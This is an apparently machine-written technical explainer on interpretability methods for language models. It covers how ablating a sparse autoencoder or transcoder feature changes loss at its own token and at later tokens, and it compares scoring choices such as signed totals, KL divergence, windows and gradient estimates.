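# Measuring a feature's importance by its effect on loss at all later token positions

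## How a feature at one token affects predictions at later tokens

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Large language models are usually transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. Interpretability researchers study how such a model turns input text into a prediction. One of their main tools splits the model's internal activity into many "features", each of which responds to something fairly specific in the text. A natural way to judge how much a feature matters is to remove it and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. But a feature active at one token can change the predictions made both there and at later tokens, and how it affects the later ones depends on the model's architecture.

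### Losses and the residual stream

At each position t in a text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

$$L_t = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the model assigns the correct next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it assigns a probability of one in a hundred. The prediction at each position is for the token that follows it. One pass over a document gives a loss at every position, and training lowers the average of these losses.

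Loss tends to fall as a document goes on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th to measure how much the model gains from the extra context. This gap can exist only if information about early tokens reaches later positions.

The model keeps a vector called the residual stream at every token position. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector for the token, and each layer adds its output to it. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score (a logit) for each possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

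A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (a small feed-forward network). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write them like this, for layer l, position t and attention heads h:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x^{(l,t)};\, x^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

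The superscripts show that the MLP takes in only the vector at position t, while the attention heads take in the vectors at positions 1 to t.

### Attention runs one way

An attention head uses the residual stream to compute a query at the position doing the reading, and a key and a value at every position it might read from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position's value. The head then adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream at the reading position. Keys and values are the only parts of the layer through which earlier tokens enter, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) point out in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*. Without attention, a model would have to predict each next token from the current token alone, so it could at best learn which tokens tend to follow which.

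A causal mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, because otherwise the model could look up the token it was supposed to predict. A change at position t can therefore affect any later position but no earlier one. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) changed one field in a prompt, such as the status of an order, and found that the keys and values the model stored for the tokens before that field deviated by exactly 0.0.

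### Features and what it means to ablate one

The individual numbers in a residual-stream vector rarely mean much by themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each feature as a pair of directions, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes to it. Written out for feature number i, with reading direction r and writing direction w, the network computes

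$$a_i = \sigma(r_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c_0 + \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

where x is the model's vector, x̂ is the reconstruction and the c's are learned constants. The number a is the feature's activation at that token, and the function σ keeps most activations at zero. The writing direction, usually called the decoder direction, is what the feature contributes to the residual stream. Some papers say "latent" instead of "feature".

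A transcoder is built like an SAE but is trained to produce an MLP's output from its input. Its features therefore describe what the layer computes rather than what a vector contains. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found only around a hundred active at a typical token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, openly released SAEs and a type of transcoder for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

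These dictionaries are not always close approximations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their features, the new model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. Ablation avoids some of this error because it leaves in place whatever the dictionary failed to capture. To ablate a feature at a token, the researcher sets its activation to zero, which amounts to subtracting its activation times its decoder direction from the model's own vector there. The researcher then runs the rest of the model and compares the losses with and without the ablation. The change in loss at the ablated token is the feature's own-position effect, and the change summed over all later tokens is its later-position effect.

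When we run the rest of the model, we have to recompute where the attention heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed when they trace how one feature drives another. This makes the tracing tractable, but it leaves out any influence a feature has on where a head attends, and some features matter mainly through that influence.

In a typical ablation, Liu and Deng removed features whose decoder directions pointed clearly at particular output tokens, and measured the change in the associated token's score as the next token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features that wrote vectors of the same size but pointed at no particular token. This is decent evidence that the first group does what its weights suggest. It is very little evidence about whether the comparison features do nothing, because the test measures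 only one token's score at one position. Liu and Deng note that such a feature might alter the key at its position, and so change how much later tokens attend to that position.

### A record of the previous token

Suppose token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A has now appeared again. B is a good guess for the next token. To make that guess, the model has to find the earlier B, but B itself contains no information about which token came before it, so the model has to add that information at B's position.

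Olsson and colleagues describe the circuit, which requires two attention heads in different layers. As the model processes B, a "previous-token head" in an early layer attends one position back and records in B's residual stream that the preceding token was A. Much later in the text, at the second A, an "induction head" in a later layer forms a query that matches this record. It attends to B and copies B's identity forward, which raises the score for B as the next token. A model with one attention layer can't do this, because the record has to exist before the induction head computes its keys.

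*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a prompt whose first sentence ends with "Aunt Sally" and whose second sentence breaks off just after another "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" as the next word. At the first "Sally", a particular set of attention heads builds a feature for "last token was Aunt" from the "Aunt" before it. At the second "Aunt", a small group of heads attends back to "Sally" and carries its identity over, partly because "Sally" has features marking it as the name of an aunt or uncle.

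"Sally" carries both the name itself and a label recording that "Aunt" came before, which the model can use to find the name at later tokens. The label is useful at the second "Aunt", but it probably doesn't help much at "Sally", where the model has to predict a full stop rather than a comma or "and".

To test the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names instead. They tested only one prompt, and the features they removed are closely related to "last token was Aunt" but don't include it. They suspect they needed so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they held the remaining attention patterns fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. With "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally", they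 found two separate matches directing attention to "Sue", one on the token "Mary" and one on aunts and uncles. Ablating a single feature may therefore understate the effect of the mechanism it belongs to.

In natural text, features vary in how much they help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes a task designed so that one feature gives no such help at first but is needed later. The first half of each sequence is random tokens, and the second half draws on the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. During the first half, the feature "the preceding token is A" cannot improve the next prediction, but the second half is unpredictable without it. Transformers learn the feature because the losses at later positions also shape what the model computes at earlier ones.

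The same arrangement also occurs with looser matches than repeated words. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a piece of verse. At the word "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", because a feature on that line break recorded that it followed an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as its prediction, so the feature affected what the model predicted at the next rhyme.

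It is less clear how much of a model's gain from context comes from induction. Olsson and colleagues say they have strong causal evidence that induction accounts for most of the gain in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for large models. The example only requires that such features exist and that later predictions depend on them, not that induction accounts for most of the gain.

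### Where later effects can arise

Some features cannot affect later predictions, whatever they represent. Take a transcoder feature on the MLP of the final layer. No attention layer comes after it, so what it writes goes to the unembedding at its own position and nowhere else. The same holds for an SAE feature on the residual stream after the last layer. A feature at the last token of a text has no later-position effect either, since there are no later predictions to change. In these cases the effect is exactly zero, and a measurement that gave anything else would point to a bug. (All this assumes a fixed text. If the model were generating, a changed prediction could produce a different next token, and everything after would depend on that token.)

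A feature in an early layer can affect later predictions through a great many paths. Kamath and colleagues note that the number of paths through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Suppose a model has 8 heads per layer and 10 layers remaining after the feature. At each layer, the information can stay in the residual stream or go through one of the heads, so there are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible paths, not counting the different intermediate tokens at which a path might stop.

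Li showed that those stops matter by giving models a rule and a field, for example that an order can be cancelled only if its status is "pending", and then changing the status. On Llama-3.1-8B, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, updating only the keys and values at the field itself did essentially nothing to the decision. The decision changed completely when Li recomputed everything after the field. The model had already worked out the conclusion while reading the prompt and stored it at later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks, which the decision drew on. Swapping in new keys and values at the eight most influential later tokens recovered 74 to 79% of the change, while eight random ones recovered at most 3.5%. These are mostly short, artificial decision problems, and in tasks closer to plain lookup the field itself did contribute. Still, a researcher who checked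 only whether the final token attends to the field would wrongly conclude that the field hardly matters.

Later layers seem to affect later tokens less than earlier layers do, even though they have routes forward. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time, but only for tokens up to a randomly chosen point, and measured what changed after that point. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed very little, except for a few layers at the very top. They used only ten maths problems, but they recorded the largest change anywhere rather than the average, so a rare strong effect on those problems should have shown up.

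Earlier tests by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz support the same conclusion, with more exceptions. The researchers replaced the vectors of all previous tokens with random ones at a chosen layer. On a task that involved naming a country's capital, three 32-layer models performed normally when the replacement was made in roughly the top 30% of layers. On single-digit arithmetic, a maths-tuned model performed normally only when it was made in the top 10%. On a reading-comprehension test, two of the three models stayed slightly below normal performance whichever layer was chosen.

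Both experiments interfere with whole layers, so they are weak evidence about single features. A layer that contributes little to later tokens overall could still contain a few features that later tokens depend on. Accuracy on short answers is also a less sensitive measure than loss. Together, the architecture and these tests suggest only that large effects on later positions are most likely to come from features in the lower half of the network, at tokens with plenty of text after them.

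Some features matter mainly for predictions at later tokens. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally." and "Aunt" appears again a sentence later. At "Sally", the model has a feature for "the last token was Aunt", which an induction head uses at the second "Aunt" to predict "Sally" again. A researcher who ablates this feature at the first "Sally" and checks only the prediction of the full stop will probably see very little change, and might reasonably conclude that the feature is unimportant. This check misses the feature's effect on the prediction after the second "Aunt".

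## Splitting a feature's effect on loss by token position

To catch an effect like the one at the second "Aunt", a researcher has to keep track of two positions: the token where the ablation happens, called the source position t, and the token where the prediction changes, called the readout position s. For one feature in one text, define

$$E(t,s) = L_s^{\,\text{feature ablated at } t} - L_s$$

E(t,s) is the loss at position s with the feature ablated at position t, minus the loss at s without the ablation. It is measured in nats because the loss uses natural logarithms. A positive value means the feature helped the model's prediction at s. Because of the causal mask, E(t,s) is exactly zero whenever s comes before t.

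The effects described earlier can now be written as sums, where N is the last position with a next token to predict:

$$\text{own}(t) = E(t,t), \qquad \text{later}(t) = \sum_{s=t+1}^{N} E(t,s), \qquad \text{total}(t) = \text{own}(t) + \text{later}(t)$$

The total divided by the number of predictions in the text is the change in the text's average loss.

A feature fires at many tokens, so its score is the average of total(t) over the positions where it fires. Researchers differ on which firings to include. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) averages over every active position in 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens and excludes features with fewer than five active positions. Rofin and colleagues, like Liu and Deng, ablate where the feature fires most strongly, which probably overstates its typical effect because the ablation subtracts a larger vector there.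 An average over firings also ignores how often the feature fires, so a feature that lowers loss by one nat once in a million tokens gets a high score but has almost no effect on the model's overall loss.

The choice of source position can decide the result by itself. A standard test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) first ablated the 100 features with the highest estimated importance for this task only at the final token, where the model makes its prediction. Of these, 98 were never active there, so ablating them did nothing. Ablating the features where they were active, mostly at the names, removed something for all 100. Liu and Deng have the opposite problem because they end the prompt at the token where the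 feature peaks, which leaves no later readouts.

E(t,s) also covers only one source position at a time. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) documents that SAE features can stay active over long runs of tokens. Suppose a feature for "this text is in French" fires on forty tokens in a row. Ablating it at one token leaves it active on the other thirty-nine, so each single ablation may barely change the loss even if ablating all forty would raise it substantially. The single-source effects therefore don't have to add up to the joint effect. Ablating the whole run at once would measure the joint effect, but it wouldn't show which token was responsible.

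### Three invented features

Suppose three features fire at the same token near the end of a text, when five predictions remain, including the one at that token. The numbers are made up, and each row comes from one ablation.

| Feature | E(t,t) | E(t,t+1) | E(t,t+2) | E(t,t+3) | E(t,t+4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

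Feature A could be one that predicts a closing bracket, lowering loss at its own token and having no effect afterwards. B could be one that represents "the last token was Aunt", which barely affects loss at its own token but steadily lowers it at later ones. C might make a particular name more likely for a while, which lowers loss when that name comes up and raises it when a different name does.

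There are at least three reasonable ways to score them. The researcher can use the own-position effect alone, add up all five numbers with their signs, or drop the minus signs first and then add. Now call a feature dead if its score is below 0.05. (Researchers more often use "dead" for a feature that never fires. All three of these fire.)

| Score | A | B | C | Order | Dead at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
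| Own-position effect | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | A, C, B | B and C |
| Signed total | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.03 | B, A, C | C |
| Absolute total | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.51 | C, B, A | none |

Each feature ranks first under one rule and last under another. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, and how often real features behave like B or C has to be measured.

A feature can pass a cutoff of 0.05 more easily on a total just because a total has more terms. Here, though, raising the cutoff for the two totals to 0.25, five times as high for five times as many readouts, leaves the last column unchanged, so the extra terms alone don't explain why features pass on the totals.

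### Whether a feature helps and whether it matters

C's absolute total is seventeen times its signed total. The signed total shows whether a feature helps the model predict on balance, and C barely does. The absolute total measures how much a feature affects the predictions, whether it helps or hurts them, and C has a larger effect than the other two features.

Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic draw this distinction for a model's weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). In their terms, a weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output, and its helpfulness is the average signed change in loss when they ablate it. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million "virtual weights". Each connects, for example, an input token or transcoder feature to an output token.

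Some of these weights are only harmful. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "E" has to follow "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. The proposed explanation is that the model has to fit far more connections into the residual stream than it has room for, so some harmful connections are included with the useful ones.

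Most weights are less clear-cut, and the arithmetic shows why. Take a weight that adds an amount a to the logit of token j, and let p be the probability the model gives to j with the weight in place. Turner and colleagues derive the change in loss from removing it:

$$\Delta L = \log\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-a})\right) + a \cdot [\text{the next token is } j]$$

The bracket is 1 if j comes next and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.3 and a = 1, removing the weight cuts the probability of j from 30% to 14%. The loss then goes up by 0.79 if j comes next and down by 0.21 if anything else does. So the same contribution lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, and it lowers the average loss only if j comes next more than 21% of the time. The formula is for a direct effect on one logit, but the same problem arises at each position when a feature raises the odds of a name at fifty later tokens.

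KL divergence avoids the sign problem by ignoring which token actually came next. It compares the model's whole predicted distribution p at the readout with the distribution p′ after the ablation:

$$D(t,s) = \sum_v p_s(v) \log \frac{p_s(v)}{p'_s(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the resulting KL divergence is never negative. In the example it is 0.09 nats. If j comes next 30% of the time, the average change in loss is also 0.09, because, as Rofin and colleagues show, the KL divergence equals the expected change in loss when the model's predictions match the true distribution of the text. If j comes next only 10% of the time, the KL divergence is still 0.09, but removing the weight lowers the average loss by 0.11. The two measures differ where the model is wrong about the text, as it is about "utions".

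Turner and colleagues estimated the average helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. A little under half were helpful on average, about an eighth averaged zero, and roughly 40% were harmful, though many of these were too close to zero to be sure. The harm was small, and in total the helpful weights in the sample helped about thirteen times as much as the harmful ones hurt. Every sampled weight at the very top of the effectiveness ranking was helpful, while the middle had a mix of helpful and harmful weights.

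This suggests that signed and unsigned scores will mostly rank the most important parts of a model similarly and the middling ones differently. The evidence is only suggestive for features that affect later tokens, because the transcoder features in this model come after its only attention layer and can't affect later tokens. When effects are summed over hundreds of later readouts, positive and negative ones have many more chances to cancel, and we can't learn from a one-layer model how often they do.

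Signed scores can also take a lot of data to estimate. Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens of text to estimate the helpfulness of each weight, because its effect varied so much between batches. A feature whose signed score is near zero on a few hundred texts might do nothing, or it might, like C, have positive and negative effects that cancel. The unsigned score distinguishes these cases, so it makes sense to report both scores.

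For the unsigned score, KL divergence is a better choice than absolute loss, at least in long texts. Suppose an ablation shifts the logit of a 30% token by only 0.01 at each of 2,000 later readouts. Each prediction barely changes, but the absolute changes in loss would add up to about 8.4 nats, making the feature look very important. The KL divergences would add up to only about 0.02, because KL divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while absolute changes in loss accumulate without canceling. KL divergence is harder to approximate with little computation, however, since *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* points out that a linear gradient estimate of it is always zero. Absolute loss also misses some real changes. If an ablation moves probability from "cat" to "dog" and the next word is "fish", the loss doesn't change.

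Researchers who look for circuits, the subsets of a model's parts that produce some behaviour, have run into the same ambiguity. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB* that some studies look for parts that improve performance on a task and others for parts with any strong effect, good or bad, and that both call what they measure faithfulness. Their benchmark scores the two separately. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), researchers build circuits for the second score by picking the parts with the largest absolute scores. A method that correctly identifies harmful parts will therefore include them in its circuits, which then perform badly and score badly.

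*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise that one team tried in a competition built on this benchmark. The team filtered out connections whose scores were positive on some samples of a task and negative on others. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the connections that had the highest positive scores, and the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores. A similar method could work for features, although filtering for consistent signs would remove C, which affects the predictions more than A or B does.

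### Sums, means and windows

The examples so far add up the effects at later tokens, but one could also take their mean. The sum measures how much one firing of the feature changes the rest of the text, while the mean measures how strongly it changes a typical prediction. Feature B's total of 0.46 is a mean of 0.092 over five readouts. If the text continued for another 45 tokens on which B had no effect, the total would stay at 0.46 but the mean would fall to 0.009. That is well under the cutoff, so B would be classified as dead instead of alive only because the document was longer.

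A fixed window avoids this by counting the same number of readouts after every firing. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ablated SAE features of the small language model GPT-2 one at a time and recorded the changes in the logits at the ablated token and the 15 after it. To measure how concentrated the effects were on a few output tokens, they pooled all 16 positions into one number, so they did not separate the effect at the ablated token from the effects at later ones. Rofin and colleagues separated them by measuring KL divergence at each readout, in texts that ran for ten tokens past the feature's peak. They dropped features whose summed KL divergence averaged less than 0.05, which left 14,565 of 16,384.

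A window leaves out any effect a feature has on loss at positions beyond it. If we stop after three readouts in the invented example, the signed totals become 0.32 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.04 for C, and A moves back ahead of B. In real text, a name might not come up again for several hundred tokens, and a ten-token window would miss the effect of a feature that helps predict the name when it returns.

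Some evidence suggests that effects fade. In an experiment reported in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, ablating features over a run of tokens made the model's activations at those tokens less similar to its activations at a token after the run. This effect shrank with distance in every model tested except Pythia. But the experiment measured similarity between activations, which gives little direct evidence about loss. A feature that serves an induction head might have no effect for 300 tokens and then determine the next prediction.

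Summing over the whole context raises a different objection, because it gives higher totals to features that fire early. In a text with 1,000 predictions, a firing at position 10 has 990 later predictions to affect, while a firing at position 900 has only 100. If ablating either firing raises the loss on every later prediction by 0.001 nats, the total increase is 0.99 nats for the early firing and 0.10 for the late one. A feature that tends to fire in titles and opening lines would therefore outrank an equally strong one that fires throughout the text.

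Engineers have already met this bias in a related problem. To save memory, some systems delete the stored keys and values of tokens that have received little attention in total. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, found that on a sequence of 3,600 tokens this policy deleted a disproportionate share of the tokens after position 1,500. They explain it with a simple model in which each position, on average, spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. Position i then gives 1/i to each of them, and token j collects

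$$\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln\frac{n}{j}$$

With n = 3,600, the total is about 4.6 for token 36 and about 0.7 for token 1,800, even though the two tokens are assumed to be equally important.

Dividing a token's total by the number of later tokens only partly removes the advantage of early tokens. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) do this in *KVpop* when they train a model to predict which tokens will receive attention in future. In Gu and colleagues' simple model, dividing reduces the early token's advantage from nearly sevenfold to a bit over threefold. Some advantage remains because positions late in the text also spread their attention more thinly. Gu and colleagues instead add up the attention from the same block of recent positions for every token.

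Attention is only a loose analogy for loss, since a head can attend to a token without the model's prediction depending on it. For loss, whether to divide by the number of later tokens depends on how the effect changes with distance. Dividing works if ablating a feature hurts every later prediction about equally, but it overcorrects if the effect is gone after twenty tokens. For example, if two firings at positions 10 and 900 each reduce total loss by 0.46 nats, all of it in the next twenty tokens, their means would be about 0.0005 and 0.005, so the early firing would look ten times weaker despite having the same total effect.

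The early advantage may also be appropriate in some cases. If a researcher wants to know how much removing a feature raises the loss on a given text, the plain sum is the right measure, because removing an early firing with lasting effects does raise the total loss more. The advantage becomes a bias when the aim is to compare features. For that comparison, the best option is probably to count the same number of later tokens after every firing, say 200, skip firings too close to the end of the text, and report the average effect at each distance s − t. Readers could then see whether the effect had faded by the end of the window.

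### What fixed text leaves out

All these scores compare two runs of the model on the same text, so they don't measure any effect that passes through tokens the model generates.

Suppose a text contains a question, the answer "Yes" and a paragraph of reasons. At the last token of the question, ablating some feature lowers the probability of "Yes" from 90% to 10% and raises the probability of "No" to 90%. On the fixed text, the own-position effect is large, about 2.2 nats. The later-position effect may be close to zero, because the text still contains "Yes" and the model can read it. If the ablated model wrote the answer itself, it would usually write "No" and then give reasons for "No". Almost everything after the source would be different, but the later-position effect does not measure this difference.

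KL divergence captures part of this. If the unablated model wrote the texts, the KL divergences summed over all readouts equal, on average, the KL divergence between the two versions' distributions over whole continuations. In the example, that sum is about 1.8 nats, all of it at the point where the answers branch. But an ablation that swapped "big" for "large" with the same odds would also score 1.8 nats, because the sum measures how reliably the two versions would write different texts, not how much the difference matters.

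To find that out, a researcher has to let the model write and then judge the results. Rofin and colleagues did something similar, but they strengthened features instead of ablating them. For each feature, they added its direction to the residual stream at every token, sampled 64 passages of 20 tokens, and counted punctuation marks and snippets of computer code. Features whose effects came mostly at later tokens led to more of both than average. Because they intervened at every token, this result can't be traced to any one source position. Such results are also hard to split by readout position, because two generated texts that have diverged no longer share a next token on which to compare losses.

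## Computing the total effect by ablation and by gradients

Ablating each feature and running the model again gives exact scores but is slow. Gradients can estimate the effects of many ablations at once, but the estimates are sometimes badly wrong.

### Ablating one feature at one token

For one feature at one source position t, the exact procedure is:

1. Run the model on the text. Store the loss at every position and the residual-stream vectors at the SAE's layer.
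2. Encode the vector at t to get the feature's activation a.
3. Subtract a times the feature's decoder direction w from the vector at t, and leave the other positions alone.
4. Run the remaining layers, recomputing the attention patterns.
5. Record the loss at t and at every later position, and subtract the losses from step 1.

Step 3 leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) reports that this error made up 1 to 15% of the variance in its SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M. Replacing the model's vector x with an edited reconstruction x̂ would remove both the feature and the error. Suppose removing the error raises the loss by 0.2 nats and removing the feature raises it by 0.01. The feature would then score about 0.21, while a feature with no effect would score 0.2.

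It is not entirely clear which of these Rofin and colleagues did, because their main text describes a subtraction and their appendix describes replacing the vector with the SAE's output. If they replaced the vector and compared the result with the original model, part of every feature's measured effect comes from the reconstruction error, which makes the features look more alike than they are.

One run gives the loss at every readout for that source, but it takes much more compute than measuring the own-position effect alone. Ablating at t doesn't change anything at earlier tokens, so the researcher can reuse those tokens' stored keys and values and recompute only position t to get the own-position effect. The later-position effect requires recomputing every token after t as well, which is about 500 times as many tokens for a firing in the middle of a 1,000-token text. This may be one reason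 researchers often stop at the own-position effect.

The number of runs is a bigger problem. Features that are inactive at t need no run because they have no effect there, but if 100 features fire at each token, a 1,000-token text still needs 100,000 runs for a single layer. Neurons need even more runs, because nearly all of them are active at every token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron-token pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B model.

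Researchers therefore ablate only a sample of firings, most often the strongest ones. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, shows that the tokens this selects depend on the SAE as well as the model. Noël trained six SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from the same starting point, so that a given feature number meant the same thing in each. For any two of them, a feature's strongest activation fell on the same token only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% if the tokens had been picked at random from the feature's firings. Differences between SAEs in the effects of particular features made up 7.6% of the variance in measured effects, and essentially none once Noël ablated at the same tokens in all six.

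Noël measured KL divergence at the source and at one and three tokens after it. Which firing is measured should matter even more for a total over the whole text, because it also determines how much text follows and whether any of that text depends on the feature. A random sample of firings is safer than the strongest firing alone.

### Ablating a feature wherever it fires

Ablating a feature at all its firings at once takes less compute, since it needs only one run per feature per text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) does this at every position except the first. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating one feature throughout the prompt raises this to 0.403, so the feature was raising the loss on "Turkish" by about 0.14 nats.

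If we ablate a feature at several positions at once, we can't always tell which firing affected the loss at a given token. Suppose a feature fires at tokens 10 and 40, and ablating it at both raises the loss at token 40 by 0.3 nats. The increase could come from removing the firing at token 40, the earlier firing at token 10, or some combination of the two.

One run can still partly separate a feature's own-position effect from its later-position effect. At tokens where the feature doesn't fire, any change in loss must be a later-position effect of an earlier firing. At the first firing, the change must be an own-position effect. At the second and later firings, the change can include both. One run therefore separates most of the two effects when the feature fires rarely, but almost none when it fires on every token of a long passage.

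Ablating one firing at a time has a different weakness, because the same information may be available at another token. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior it was known to be tied to. They suggest that the information was often split across several features, or that the model recovered it from other tokens. They give no figures for this check, but because of it they strengthened features instead of ablating them. Later layers can also compensate for a missing feature, which researchers call self-repair.

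The problem is probably worse in deep layers. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports that in five models, features in deeper layers tend to stay active for longer runs of tokens, so a single ablation there leaves more neighbouring firings in place. Shuffling the tokens' positions mostly removed this trend, so more frequent firing in deep layers doesn't fully explain it.

The sum of the single effects can be larger or smaller than the joint effect. If two tokens both record a fact and either is enough, ablating one doesn't change the loss, but ablating both might raise it by 0.5 nats. If both are necessary, ablating either one might raise the loss by the same 0.5 nats as ablating both, so the single effects add up to 1.0. Running single and joint ablations on a sample of texts would show which case is more common for a given feature.

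### One backward pass for the signed total

A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as an activation changes. Multiplying it by the size of the ablation gives an estimate of the ablation's effect. Since ablating the feature at t takes its activation from a to zero,

$$E(t,s) \approx -a_t \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial a_t}$$

If raising the activation lowers the loss, the gradient is negative and the estimate is positive, as it should be for a helpful feature. Now add up the readouts:

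$$\text{total}(t) \approx -a_t \sum_{s=t}^{N} \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial a_t} = -a_t \frac{\partial}{\partial a_t} \sum_{s=1}^{N} L_s = -a_t\, w \cdot \nabla_{x_t} \sum_{s=1}^{N} L_s$$

The sum can start at 1 instead of t because the causal mask makes the extra terms zero. The last expression contains the gradient of the summed loss with respect to the vector at t. Backpropagation computes this gradient for every token and layer in one backward pass. Computing a feature's effect then takes only one dot product per firing.

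The gradient of the ordinary training loss already includes the effects at all later tokens. Training code usually averages the loss over tokens, so the researcher usually has to multiply the gradient by the number of tokens, N, to get the total effect.

This is a version of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another prompt. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* describes a convenient way to implement it for SAEs, which is to replace x with x + x̂ − sg(x̂), where "sg" means that a quantity is treated as a constant when computing gradients. The two copies of x̂ cancel, so the model's output doesn't change, but gradients can still flow through the features.

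Guo and colleagues compared gradient estimates with real ablations for SAEs on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When an ablation had any effect, the estimate had the right sign 91 to 97% of the time. But they measured the effect on the probability of one answer, and a total over hundreds of later losses has many more terms that could be estimated badly. Marks and colleagues also found the estimates accurate in Pythia-70M, except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where they were too small. This exception matters because features in the lower layers are the most likely to have large effects on later tokens.

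Researchers can also sum the loss over only selected token positions. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, gave Gemma 1 2B lists of examples such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast → slow". When they used only the last answer's loss, features relevant to the task often had large negative effects on the other pairs. They suspected that the gradients weakened on the way back to earlier pairs, or that the model predicted the last answer mostly by copying. They switched to summing the loss over every pair except the first.

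### Separating own-position and later-position effects

The backward pass gives one number for each firing, which is the sum of its own-position effect and all its later-position effects. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show that the training gradient is also a sum of this kind, with one term for each pair of a source position and a readout at or after it. The terms where both are at the same position are the own-position effects, and the rest are the later-position effects.

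To get the diagonal by itself, the researcher can block the gradient wherever one token reads from another. At each attention layer, the software treats the keys and values from earlier tokens as constants, while the current token's own query, key and value stay as they are. Rofin and colleagues point out that this is enough, since attention is the only route between positions. The blocking doesn't remove any of the own-position effect either, because information that leaves position t for a later token can't come back. (Myopic training uses the same blocking while a model is being trained.)

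A backward pass with this blocking therefore estimates own(t) for every firing in the text. Subtracting it from the ordinary estimate gives later(t).

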